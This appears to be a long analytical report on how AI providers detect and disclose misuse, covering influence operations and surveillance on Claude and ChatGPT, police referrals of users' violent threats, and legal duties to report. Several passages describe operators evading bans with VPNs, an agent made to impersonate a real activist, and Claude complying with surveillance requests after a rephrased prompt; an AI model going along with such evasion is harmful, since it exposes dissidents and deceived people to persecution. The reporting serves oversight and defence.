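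A ban has a more definite drawback, because OpenAI stops receiving the status reports. OpenAI gives no date for the ban, but its latest dated check of the dissidents' accounts was on 30 November 2025, almost three months before it published the report. After the ban, OpenAI could follow the unit's activity only through public posts. An intelligence service might well have left such a good source alone and kept reading. If OpenAI had done that, it would have been knowingly serving people it believed were persecuting dissidents.

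A Russian operation known as Stop News returned to ChatGPT after a ban. OpenAI had exposed it in October 2024, and a year later it was using ChatGPT to write video scripts and translate them into French. OpenAI cited an assessment by VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign influence online, that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their findings.

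Operators can also spread their work across several companies, so that each company sees only part of it. OpenAI once linked an operation it had disrupted to one that Anthropic later exposed, and credited Anthropic's published details for the match. The investigation into the African articles began with a lead from Meta.

OpenAI does not mention warning Takaichi, the Chinese dissidents or any African government. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI did share information with the relevant authorities in the October 2026 cases. OpenAI had the plan against Takaichi on its servers for perhaps two weeks before the hashtag appeared, long enough to alert Takaichi's staff if anyone at the company had read the refused request by then.

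## Anthropic's September 2026 report: governments and an exiled opposition group in the same records

Most of the operations OpenAI has exposed served a government or a paying client. Anthropic has found many of those among Claude's users too, but it has also found a movement that wants to bring down a government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers Iranian state bodies that used Claude against the opposition and an opposition network that used Claude on people inside Iran.

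Anthropic's first threat-intelligence report, in March 2025, included one commercial influence network. In August, Anthropic (2025) described cases of romance scams, stolen payment cards and synthetic identities. In November the company described a China-linked hacking campaign that had breached a small number of organisations (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*). The September 2026 report is much broader, covering nine influence operations and a separate group of surveillance cases, as well as hacking, fraud, weapons software and biological misuse, all from December 2025 to August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called it the company's most detailed account of misuse.

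### The activist whose account an AI ran

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) took part in the 1979 revolution, then fell out with the new Islamic Republic and began attacking it. A bombing in 1981 killed the chief justice and dozens of other officials, and the government executed thousands of the group's supporters. The MEK's leaders fled to France and founded the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). According to the European Union Agency for Asylum's *Treatment of Individuals Affiliated with MEK by Government* (2025), the MEK now operates outside Iran, and the NCRI, widely seen as its political wing, presents itself as an alternative parliament.

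Anthropic found people aligned with the two groups working through a shared AI agent called "Viktor", which ran on Claude. One user had the agent clone a real activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to pick up his style. The user then told it in Persian that it was now that person, and it held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, none of them realised an AI was involved. The impersonation accounts also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 people at once. Anthropic does not say how the operators reached the activist's contacts, or whether he knew.

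The network then analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people there by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to tailor messages to each group. The same files would be very useful to Iran's security services.

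The network's other work was more ordinary propaganda. It used AI to create speakers who looked like average Iranians and promoted the ten-point plan of Maryam Rajavi, the NCRI's president. It left the MEK's name out of the first posts on its Instagram accounts to make the accounts seem neutral. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, because the content circulated mainly through the network's own outlets and amplifier accounts.

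Former members had already accused the MEK of a similar deception. The Intercept (2020) reported that "Heshmat Alavi", supposedly an Iranian activist who wrote for the press, was a team of MEK members based mainly in Albania. The Intercept's sources included a defector who had helped run the persona. Whoever ran the Alavi account replied that the name was a pseudonym and that revealing the writer's identity would endanger their family. If Anthropic is right, the Telegram operation was a worse deception, because the contacts had reason to trust the person they thought they were talking to.

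### Iranian offices that hid their location and gave their names

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran. The users of three accounts got around the block with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. They then repeatedly told Claude their location, institution and job.

The user of one account worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of the culture ministry. Another account belonged to the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third was linked to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

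Much of what they wanted was office work, such as doctrine manuals, campaign plans, databases of targets, and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The Mashhad office ran a content factory called "Catapult", in which dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to the services. The Bina official's account generated messages in the voice of a spokesperson for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. During a campaign about the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the network attributed false claims to American research institutes, including RAND and Brookings.

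Anthropic separately banned 16 accounts belonging to two units it ties to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit had seven departments, with offices across the provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, based in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering. Its main product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times, that harvested people's identities from social networks.

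Both units fed a case-management system called Arman. Each person's file listed their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". These users were looking for the government's opponents, so someone could have used their usage records to warn the people on the list.

### A file addressed to Emirati officials

In another case, one user ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In each of hundreds of sessions, a doctrine file gave Claude the mission of helping to break up the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The file also named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the intended recipients of the work.

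The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and compiled dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Claude drafted testimony for two people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, on the condition that neither speech mentioned the UAE.

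This is probably the report's best example of how usage records can reveal what outsiders can't see. A diplomat listening to the speeches would have heard what sounded like two independent witnesses, but Anthropic's records contained the draft and the instruction to leave out the sponsor.

### From text to attribution

Investigators of fake accounts usually look first for technical links, such as a shared phone number or internet connection. The MEK-aligned accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic connected them largely through what the users wrote. The same playbook appeared in every workspace, and one user had loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the agent's memory for others to reuse. Users regularly referred to the MEK's leadership and used the phrase "per our contract". At least four worked for official NCRI media outlets.

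A user's claim about who employs them is weak evidence by itself. The user may be asking Claude to play a role, or may be a freelancer who hopes for a contract and writes as if the client had already hired them.

Documents are somewhat better evidence. The three Iranian propaganda offices produced files with institutional footers, which would be odd for an outsider to add to private drafts. But a footer can be copied. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used the original design files to forge letters from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry.

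Account telemetry is the technical data an account generates, such as login times, internet addresses and device details. Anthropic used telemetry and public sources to link the Bina account to the director-level official, but it did not publish the data. How much telemetry a provider should collect is in dispute. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026) records an allegation that Anthropic's coding tool secretly marked the prompts of users in China or behind Chinese proxies. This incident database entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views.

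Shared infrastructure ranges from excellent to almost worthless as evidence. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one operator because they all ran from a single deployment, and it identified the operator as LKM, a French advertising agency. In two Chinese surveillance cases, it found only that the users had connected through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, which many unrelated customers might also use.

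The evidence is most convincing where it matches public information. Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, posted text on X that was identical to text Claude had generated. Public sources also confirmed the roles of the people in charge of the Mashhad office.

Anthropic sometimes adds a confidence level to its judgements, as intelligence agencies do, to show how good it thinks the evidence is. It had medium confidence that a contractor, rather than a Chinese state body, ran one "public opinion monitoring" operation. It had only low confidence in the same judgement about a user who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

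| Case | Main clues in the records | Support Anthropic describes from elsewhere | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEK-aligned network | Shared playbook and doctrine, references to the leadership | Operators' jobs at NCRI outlets | None given |
| Three Iranian propaganda offices | Users named their employers; branded footers | Public information on the people involved | None given |
| Two Iranian security units | Work on the Arman system, tasks from senior officials | None | High |
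| UAE operation | Doctrine file naming its recipients | Near-identical posts on X on 4 June 2026 | High |

In the Emirati case, Anthropic says its investigation linked the operation to government officials and that the user funded the influencer network. But it published too little for an outsider to tell whether the user was a state employee or an ambitious contractor, and a confidence level alone can't settle that. A file that names officials as readers doesn't prove that they ordered the work or ever received it.

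### OpenAI's tip about Kenya

OpenAI told Anthropic about a user in Kenya who had returned to its service after earlier enforcement. Anthropic searched its records and found one person using Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Many of them praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election.

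The same person used an identical template to advertise Kenyan shops, with a link in every fifth post. That helped Anthropic recognise a commercial marketer, but the company could not identify the person or the client. Anthropic thought alignment with the ruling coalition was plausible but found no evidence of government involvement. The tweets reached almost nobody outside a small group of fake accounts and local influencers.

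OpenAI could not have seen what this user did on Claude, and Anthropic might never have looked without OpenAI's tip. Switching companies therefore protects a plotter less if the companies share information about suspicious users. The companies have not published what the tip contained. A list of banned users would give a competitor personal data on many people it had no reason to investigate, while an internet address or a distinctive phrase would expose only one suspect.

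Tips also come from people outside the industry, who can supply knowledge of a country that a provider's staff usually lack. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved.

### What "where appropriate" leaves out

Anthropic says in the report's introduction that it shared intelligence "with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate". It gave government authorities information on an Iranian user who was tracking American warships, and it contacted the authorities and the victims in a case of criminal hacking. It mentions sharing information about the UAE operation only with industry partners, and information about the three Iranian propaganda offices with industry and research partners. Anthropic says it banned the users in the MEK-aligned network, but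 does not mention telling any authority, the activist or his contacts.

The general wording could cover a list of web addresses sent to a social media company or full conversations handed to an intelligence service, and it does not identify the country. Meta was a little more precise when it removed an Iran-based network aimed at Americans, saying it had informed American law enforcement, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

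These details matter most for the MEK case, because the same records cover both the operators and the people they deceived. A police force investigating the operators would want the conversations, which contain profiles of people in Iran. Some of those people may have exchanged messages with the MEK while believing they were talking to a friend, and an Iranian court might not accept that as an excuse. The EU asylum agency's survey covers people whom the Iranian government perceives as MEK affiliates, as well as actual affiliates.

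The recipient's own politics matter too. The United States listed the MEK as a terrorist organisation until 2012, so an American agency would have had quite different reasons to keep the same files in 2010 than in 2026.

Each organisation that receives a copy of Anthropic's files on Iranians is also another place hackers could steal them from. RRM Canada's *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots* describes an operation that began in July 2025 against five journalists at the exile broadcaster Iran International. The hackers published material ranging from identity documents to intimate content, and some posts received as many as 225,000 views.

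Anthropic did not name the profiled Iranians or the activist, which greatly reduces the immediate danger, but it published the handles of accounts and websites in the network. Within a day, Radio Farda's *گزارش آنتروپیک از نقش هوش مصنوعی در عملیات تبلیغاتی و امنیتی* covered the news in Persian, mentioning both the state bodies and the MEK-linked network. Iranian security officers could presumably read it and start checking who had been in contact with the accounts Anthropic had listed.

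### Whether a company should expose an opposition movement

The people the network deceived have the best claim to be told about it. They told an impostor things they may have meant only for a fellow activist, and someone turned their words into a profile. If they know, they can cut contact and warn others. Members of the UN Human Rights Council also have an interest in knowing that a government's supporters may have written a witness's speech. Both claims hold whether the deceiver is a government or an opposition group.

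Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives the usual industry defence of this approach. Meta says it acts against deceptive behaviour and coordination, whatever the content and whether the operation is foreign or domestic. Anthropic's report is consistent with that principle because it exposed both Iran's government and the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Anthropic would have been taking sides if it had left out the MEK because it disliked the government in Tehran.

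The objection is that applying the same rule to governments and opposition groups can do far more harm to the opposition. An official at the Islamic Propaganda Organization who appears in an American company's report will probably keep their job. An Iranian whom the authorities connect to the MEK could go to prison or worse. Opposition groups in dictatorships also have legitimate reasons for secrecy that governments don't, as the reply from the Alavi account illustrates, even if that account was a fraud. Anthropic decides which of these secrets to publish without the kind of outside review that a court provides before allowing a search.

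The MEK case is weak support for this objection, because cloning a man's account and profiling his contacts goes well beyond the secrecy an opposition needs. The objection would be much stronger if a group had used Claude only to plan protests or write leaflets under false names. Anthropic's rules against coordinated fake accounts could cover the leaflets too.

The objection is also stronger against publication than against warning the victims. Anthropic could have told the activist privately and published nothing about the MEK, or published the method without the name. A private message would reach far fewer hostile readers, although it might be hard to send safely to someone in Iran.

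### How much weight the report can bear

Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that it found. They therefore show that these kinds of misuse happen, but not how often. Two of the nine influence operations favoured groups out of power, the MEK and the Awami League, which lost power in Bangladesh in 2024. This doesn't show whether governments or their opponents plot more. Anthropic has published better numbers on hacking. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the company analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Anthropic has published no similar count for influence operations or surveillance.

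The cases probably also overrepresent careless users. Anthropic could identify the Iranian institutions because their staff kept naming them. A conspirator who never mentioned an employer might escape notice, or appear in a report as an unknown person with unclear motives, like the Kenyan marketer.

Claude's safeguards did not work consistently. Claude refused the two Iranian security units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of their surveillance tools. In one Chinese case, it refused to write a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean interrogation or close monitoring. In another Chinese case, it complied through many sessions. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed all this itself. The cases also suggest that its detection systems could have missed other operations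 that used the same approach, since a request for a browser extension can look harmless if no one checks what data the extension collects.

Some of the report's summaries contain stronger claims than its case studies. In its overview of influence operations, Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". But in the Emirati case study, it says the user aimed to have the testimony delivered and that it cannot confirm whether any reached its audience. The overview of surveillance describes a Chinese religious-affairs office that had replaced many teams of analysts and was producing thousands of investigations a month. The case study describes one operator with four streams of work and gives neither figure. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeated the more dramatic version.

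Security researchers, among them Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report in the same series for giving no technical indicators that others could use to check it. The 2026 report gives many, including domains, account names and internet addresses. Outsiders can use these to check the public part of an operation, but they still have only Anthropic's word for the link to a user's conversations. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) accordingly described the misuse as alleged. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the part of the report where it accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models.

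Anthropic says it publishes these cases because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services, and because other developers and governments can learn from them. It has been fairly open about the limits of bans. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had switched to open-source models when Anthropic's enforcement became too much trouble. A consultant also built a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service with Claude's help, and that platform was already running on local models.

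### Which other providers publish

Google's reporting comes closest to that of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its threat-intelligence staff issued editions of their AI report in February, May, September and November 2026. The May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), drew on Gemini, investigations of break-ins at clients, and the group's own research, so readers need to check whether a finding came from a user's conversation with Gemini or from another source. In February, the group reported on government-backed users in North Korea, Iran, China and Russia, but had not yet seen influence operators gain any capability that fundamentally changed the threat. In November, its headline finding was that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed a "significant threshold".

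Meta has published threat reports since 2017 and now does so twice a year. It found that every influence network described in its August 2026 report used generative AI, but it caught them through their behaviour on Facebook and Instagram, not through conversations with its own chatbot, Meta AI. The report also contains early data from Meta AI, covering about a month of prompts that a classifier flagged for hacking. Nearly 92% of these prompts involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Meta gives no equivalent figures for political misuse of the chatbot.

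Microsoft publishes extensive research on hackers. In early 2024, it and OpenAI described how state-linked groups had used OpenAI's models. In July 2026, it reported on a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi, which Anthropic's report also describes. Microsoft does not seem to publish a regular series on political misuse of Copilot.

xAI, which makes Grok, and the French company Mistral do not appear to publish anything comparable, nor do the main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Plotters may still use their models. The companies may not look for political plotting, or they may look and tell only the authorities. The published cases come overwhelmingly from American companies, and those about AI conversations come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a count of them would reflect which companies publish more than which models plotters prefer.

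## Conversations reported to police in the United States and Canada

OpenAI and Anthropic usually respond to an influence operation by banning the accounts. When a user writes about killing someone, the companies may report the user to the police instead. Two such reports led to arrests in Florida in 2026. OpenAI had earlier decided not to report a user in Canada who later carried out a mass shooting.

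### A plan to kill a former partner

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a girlfriend who had just left him. He described her hobbies, the places she often went and his jealousy of other men. His messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises court records and reporting by USA Today. He planned to wait for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she refused to take him back, to shoot her and then himself.

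OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. The FBI passed two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, whose deputies arrested him about six days later, on 29 May, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), which draws on the Palm Beach Post and the arrest warrant.

The date of OpenAI's report to the FBI does not appear to be public, so it is unclear how long OpenAI and the FBI each took. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* places the threat in March. If that is right, the deadline the man set had passed almost two months before the sheriff's office saw the messages. If he made the threat in May, deputies arrested him two days before the deadline.

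Officers from the sheriff's office visited the woman, who said she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared how he would react. He had kept texting her from app-generated numbers, and she had saved screenshots of the texts, many of them threatening, which proved that he was already harassing her. Detectives compared the texts with the chats, which alone could have been a fantasy, found the same pattern of behaviour in both, and concluded that the threat was credible.

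He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

The file sent to the sheriff's office contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read it thought the man was rehearsing and planning rather than vaguely venting. The missing replies could have shown whether ChatGPT had discouraged him, encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. It is not clear whether OpenAI or the FBI left them out. OpenAI would have had some reason to, since several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to violence.

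Prosecutors charged him with three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to all three on 13 August. Under the plea deal, the judge withheld a formal conviction, gave him eight years' probation (the first two with an ankle monitor), and barred him from contacting the woman or possessing guns.

### A threat against a sheriff's office

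At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. At 1:07 the next morning she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun. These times come from the arrest report, as cited in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026).

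The report says that, as in the OpenAI case, software flagged the messages and a human team read them before contacting law enforcement. Anthropic has not confirmed this sequence (Tech Times UK, 2026, *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?*). Local media reported her arrest on 30 September, and court records list a felony charge filed that day (Constantin, 2026, *You are never truly anonymous*). The whole process therefore took four days at most, though how long Anthropic took for its part is not public.

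The evidence here is much weaker. Press accounts mention no threat sent to another person and do not say whether deputies found a gun. The sheriff said the woman told investigators she used AI like a "diary".

Her explanation might matter in court because Florida's law on written threats requires the writer to send or post the threat in a way that lets another person view it, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). Anthropic's reviewers did view it, and a prosecutor could argue that the company's policies warn users that this can happen. The defence could reply that she was writing to a machine and expected no human reader. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The court set her arraignment for 2 November, and no outcome appears to be public.

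### Threats against Anthropic

Anthropic has also reported threats against itself. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The call came more than three days after the threat, a long delay for one that a company considers imminent. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September.

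Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Anthropic told officers the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but gave them no transcripts. Without transcripts, the police could not judge his tone and had to rely on the company's description, which may have been broader than what he wrote.

On 24 November a man in Namyangju, near Seoul, got angry at one of Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which asked South Korea's National Police Agency for help, and officers traced him through his IP address. They went to his home on 2 December with a special unit on standby, found no explosives and closed the case on the spot, according to 김's *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (2026). New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) carries a similar account from the news agency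 AFP.

| Target of the threat | Known delay | Evidence outside the chat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former partner (ChatGPT) | About 6 days from the sheriff's receipt of the chats to arrest | The victim's screenshots | Guilty plea, 8 years' probation |
| Sheriff's office (Claude) | At most 4 days from first message to charge | None reported | Felony charge |
| Anthropic's chief executive (Claude) | Friday to Tuesday before Anthropic called police | None reported | No arrest by 4 September |
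| Anthropic's headquarters (Claude) | 8 days from message to home visit | None; police found no explosives | Closed on the spot |

Four cases that reached the news can't show how accurate referrals usually are. OpenAI has not said how many of its referrals led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 eight people, including six young children, died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Wikipedia's *Deaths linked to chatbots*. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier for posts describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the case internally, 爱范儿 reports. They decided that the posts did not show a credible and imminent threat, the company's standard for a referral to police. OpenAI contacted Canadian police only after the shooting.

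Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, makes the stronger claim that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack. Even if that is true, the dozen employees may not have seen a plan, because the shooter could have done some of the planning on another account after the ban.

OpenAI's decision shows a weakness in banning users but reporting only imminent threats to the police. The company thought the posts serious enough to close the account but not to call the police. After closing the account, OpenAI could not see later messages there that might have shown the threat becoming imminent, which is when a report would do most good.

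A referral might not have prevented the shooting, but it would have let Canadian police compare the posts with anything they already knew about the user, which OpenAI could not do. The Florida detectives made this kind of comparison with the woman's screenshots.

OpenAI has since published a description of its review process and begun to release a count of referrals. Its stated threshold is still "imminent and credible" harm, almost the same words its staff applied to the Tumbler Ridge account. It now acknowledges that a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a time, so its reviewers may be applying the old test more loosely. OpenAI's Florida referral is weak evidence of this, because the man had supplied all three details and would probably have met the test before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

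Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community in April. British Columbia sued Altman and the company in September, claiming they could have prevented the attack.

### What the companies' rules permit

OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to police covers only harm to others. The company does not currently report users who talk only of harming themselves, citing the privacy of those conversations, and instead directs them to crisis lines.

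Anthropic's policies set two standards for disclosure. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, covers serious harm to people or property and does not require the harm to be imminent. Its policy on government requests has a narrower exception for emergencies that may result in imminent physical harm or death. A plan to burn down an empty party office next month would meet the first standard but perhaps not the second.

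Brinsa, an AI consultant, objects that Anthropic tells users in its policies what it may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold. The policies also don't cover what happens to conversations that reviewers read and decide not to report. The criticism is fair, because all three Anthropic referrals described above became public through the police or the press, and outsiders have no way to find the cases the company decided not to report.

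Human reviewers can also fail by restoring a dangerous user's account. A woman in California has sued OpenAI over a stalker whose account the company's software had deactivated for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. According to her complaint, a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She says she later sent OpenAI a report that it called "extremely serious and troubling", but that it took no further action. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that police eventually arrested the man and that he faced four felony counts over bomb threats and an assault. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, the automated deactivation was a better decision than the human team's reversal.

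### Should companies have a duty to report?

The Stored Communications Act, the main American law on when service providers may disclose users' communications, lets a company share data voluntarily in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. It does not require the company to do so, as 爱范儿 explains, citing a University of Minnesota law review.

Supporters of a duty for AI providers can cite the one that therapists have in California. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the police but not Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who has good reason to expect serious harm to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect them. The court created that duty without a new statute, and the lawsuits against OpenAI could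 lead to a similar one.

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which two people died. His office subpoenaed the company's policies on users who threaten others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The state sued OpenAI and Altman in June.

The case for a legal duty to report is that a handful of employees should not decide cases like Tumbler Ridge in private. Legislators could set the threshold for reporting in public, and courts could correct it. Victims' protection would also no longer depend on which company's chatbot their attacker used.

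Critics worry about surveillance and harm to innocent people. Common Dreams compared Anthropic's attempts to predict violence to the "pre-crime" policing in Philip K. Dick's *Minority Report*. A therapist knows the patient, but a provider must search the messages of a billion strangers, most of whom don't mean what they write. Companies will report too much if the law punishes them for missing a killer but not for sending armed officers to the home of someone who was joking. People with violent thoughts may also stop writing about them. Those who use a chatbot as a diary could then lose a harmless outlet and any chance that the model will calm them down.

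The reach of a duty to report would depend largely on how specific a threat had to be. A duty modelled on the Tarasoff case, requiring a serious threat to an identifiable victim, would cover the man in Palm Beach County, whom OpenAI reported anyway. It would probably not cover the Tumbler Ridge posts if they named nobody. A duty broad enough to include those posts would also cover many crime writers and angry teenagers.

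### Plots that threaten nobody's life

Referral rules work reasonably well for political violence. Someone who tells a chatbot that they will shoot a minister on Friday has named a victim, a method and a time. A reviewer can see the danger with very little knowledge of the country's politics, and the police have an obvious next step.

Suppose instead that the aide from the earlier example asks for a decree suspending parliament for 90 days, starting at midnight, and a letter telling the state broadcaster what to announce. There is a target and a time, but nobody has threatened to hurt anyone. A reviewer who applied OpenAI's test literally would dismiss the case, even if the plan were complete and certain to go ahead.

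The aide may also claim to be acting lawfully. Many constitutions allow emergency rule under certain conditions, and South Korea's allows the president to declare martial law. The reviewer could recognise a self-coup only by knowing those conditions and judging whether they were met. A reviewer might have only an evening to do this, while South Korean courts took fourteen months to convict the national police chief for his part in Yoon's declaration of martial law.

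The companies' broader terms on illegal activity still allow a referral to police, since an unlawful seizure of power is a serious crime almost everywhere. But the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act requires a danger of death or serious injury, so an American provider might need another legal basis, such as the user's consent to its terms, to disclose the text of a plan for a bloodless takeover.

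A provider could stretch the existing test to cover plans that are likely to lead to violence, even if they don't threaten it. Soldiers who try to keep lawmakers out of a parliament may well shoot someone, even if the decree promises no violence. The broader test would cover a plan that mentions troops, but not one that relies on a sympathetic judge and locking the parliament's doors.

A separate rule for unlawful seizures of power would go further. It could cover orders that stop a parliament or court from meeting when that body has the legal power to overturn the order. This test is narrower than looking for an interest in emergency powers, but a company would still have to take a position on another country's constitution. Governments might also press providers to extend the rule to "subversion" by the opposition, and Chinese law already imposes reporting duties.

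### When the suspects control the police

Anthropic's report about the man in Namyangju went to the FBI and then to the National Police Agency in Seoul. A provider's warning about martial law sent along the same route in December 2024 would have reached the agency whose chief a court later jailed for his part in the insurrection. It would probably also have arrived too late. The Namyangju case took eight days, and according to investigators, Lee Kwang-woo asked ChatGPT his questions two hours before the declaration.

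A provider that reports only to the FBI also leaves the American government to decide what to do with a warning about a foreign leader. The FBI could hold the warning back or pass it to the State Department, which might weigh it against the United States' interest in keeping that leader as an ally.

If the suspects were in the White House, the FBI would be a poor choice to receive a report because it is part of the executive branch. An American provider could instead report to a state attorney general or county sheriff, since neither answers to the president. Many countries have a single national police force, so a provider there could not report to a different one.

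Another possibility is to warn the target. In Bonita Springs, the sheriff's office was both the target of the threat and the agency that made the arrest, so it had good reason to take the report seriously. Tarasoff's case also supports warning the target, because the psychologist told the police but Tarasoff still didn't know about the threat. For a plan to suspend parliament, this would mean calling the speaker, who could summon members before anyone locked the chamber.

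A speaker, however, is less able than a detective to check such a warning. The Florida detectives had several days, police powers and a victim with screenshots, while a speaker might have a few hours and some contacts in the army. Someone could also open an account in an official's name and type an invented coup plan, hoping the provider would report it. If the speaker then publicly accused the president, the false alarm could itself cause a crisis.

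The provider would also have to decide how much to hand over. If it said only that someone was planning to close parliament, it would protect the user's other conversations, but the speaker of parliament would have only the provider's word, just as the San Francisco police had only Anthropic's. The full text would be more convincing, but it would give one side in a political dispute a rival's private files.

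A provider could prepare for some of this by choosing recipients for its reports in each country, including at least one that does not answer to the head of government, and deciding what evidence each would receive. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a list of recipients.

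## Government demands for user data from American providers

Investigators can demand a user's conversations from the provider. In October 2025 a federal court in Maine unsealed the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, as Brewster reported in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (2025). Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a unit of the Department of Homeland Security, had obtained the warrant while trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried images of child sexual abuse.

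An HSI agent had been chatting undercover with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the results. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the administrator began one exchange by asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met the Star Trek character Q. Another exchange produced a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. Neither was related to the crimes, but the exact wording was so unusual that a match in OpenAI's records would almost certainly lead to a single account.

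The agents put the prompts and answers in a sworn statement, and a judge approved the warrant. Pfefferkorn writes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that the warrant covered the user's other ChatGPT conversations, the names and addresses linked to the account, and payment data. OpenAI apparently complied by providing an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

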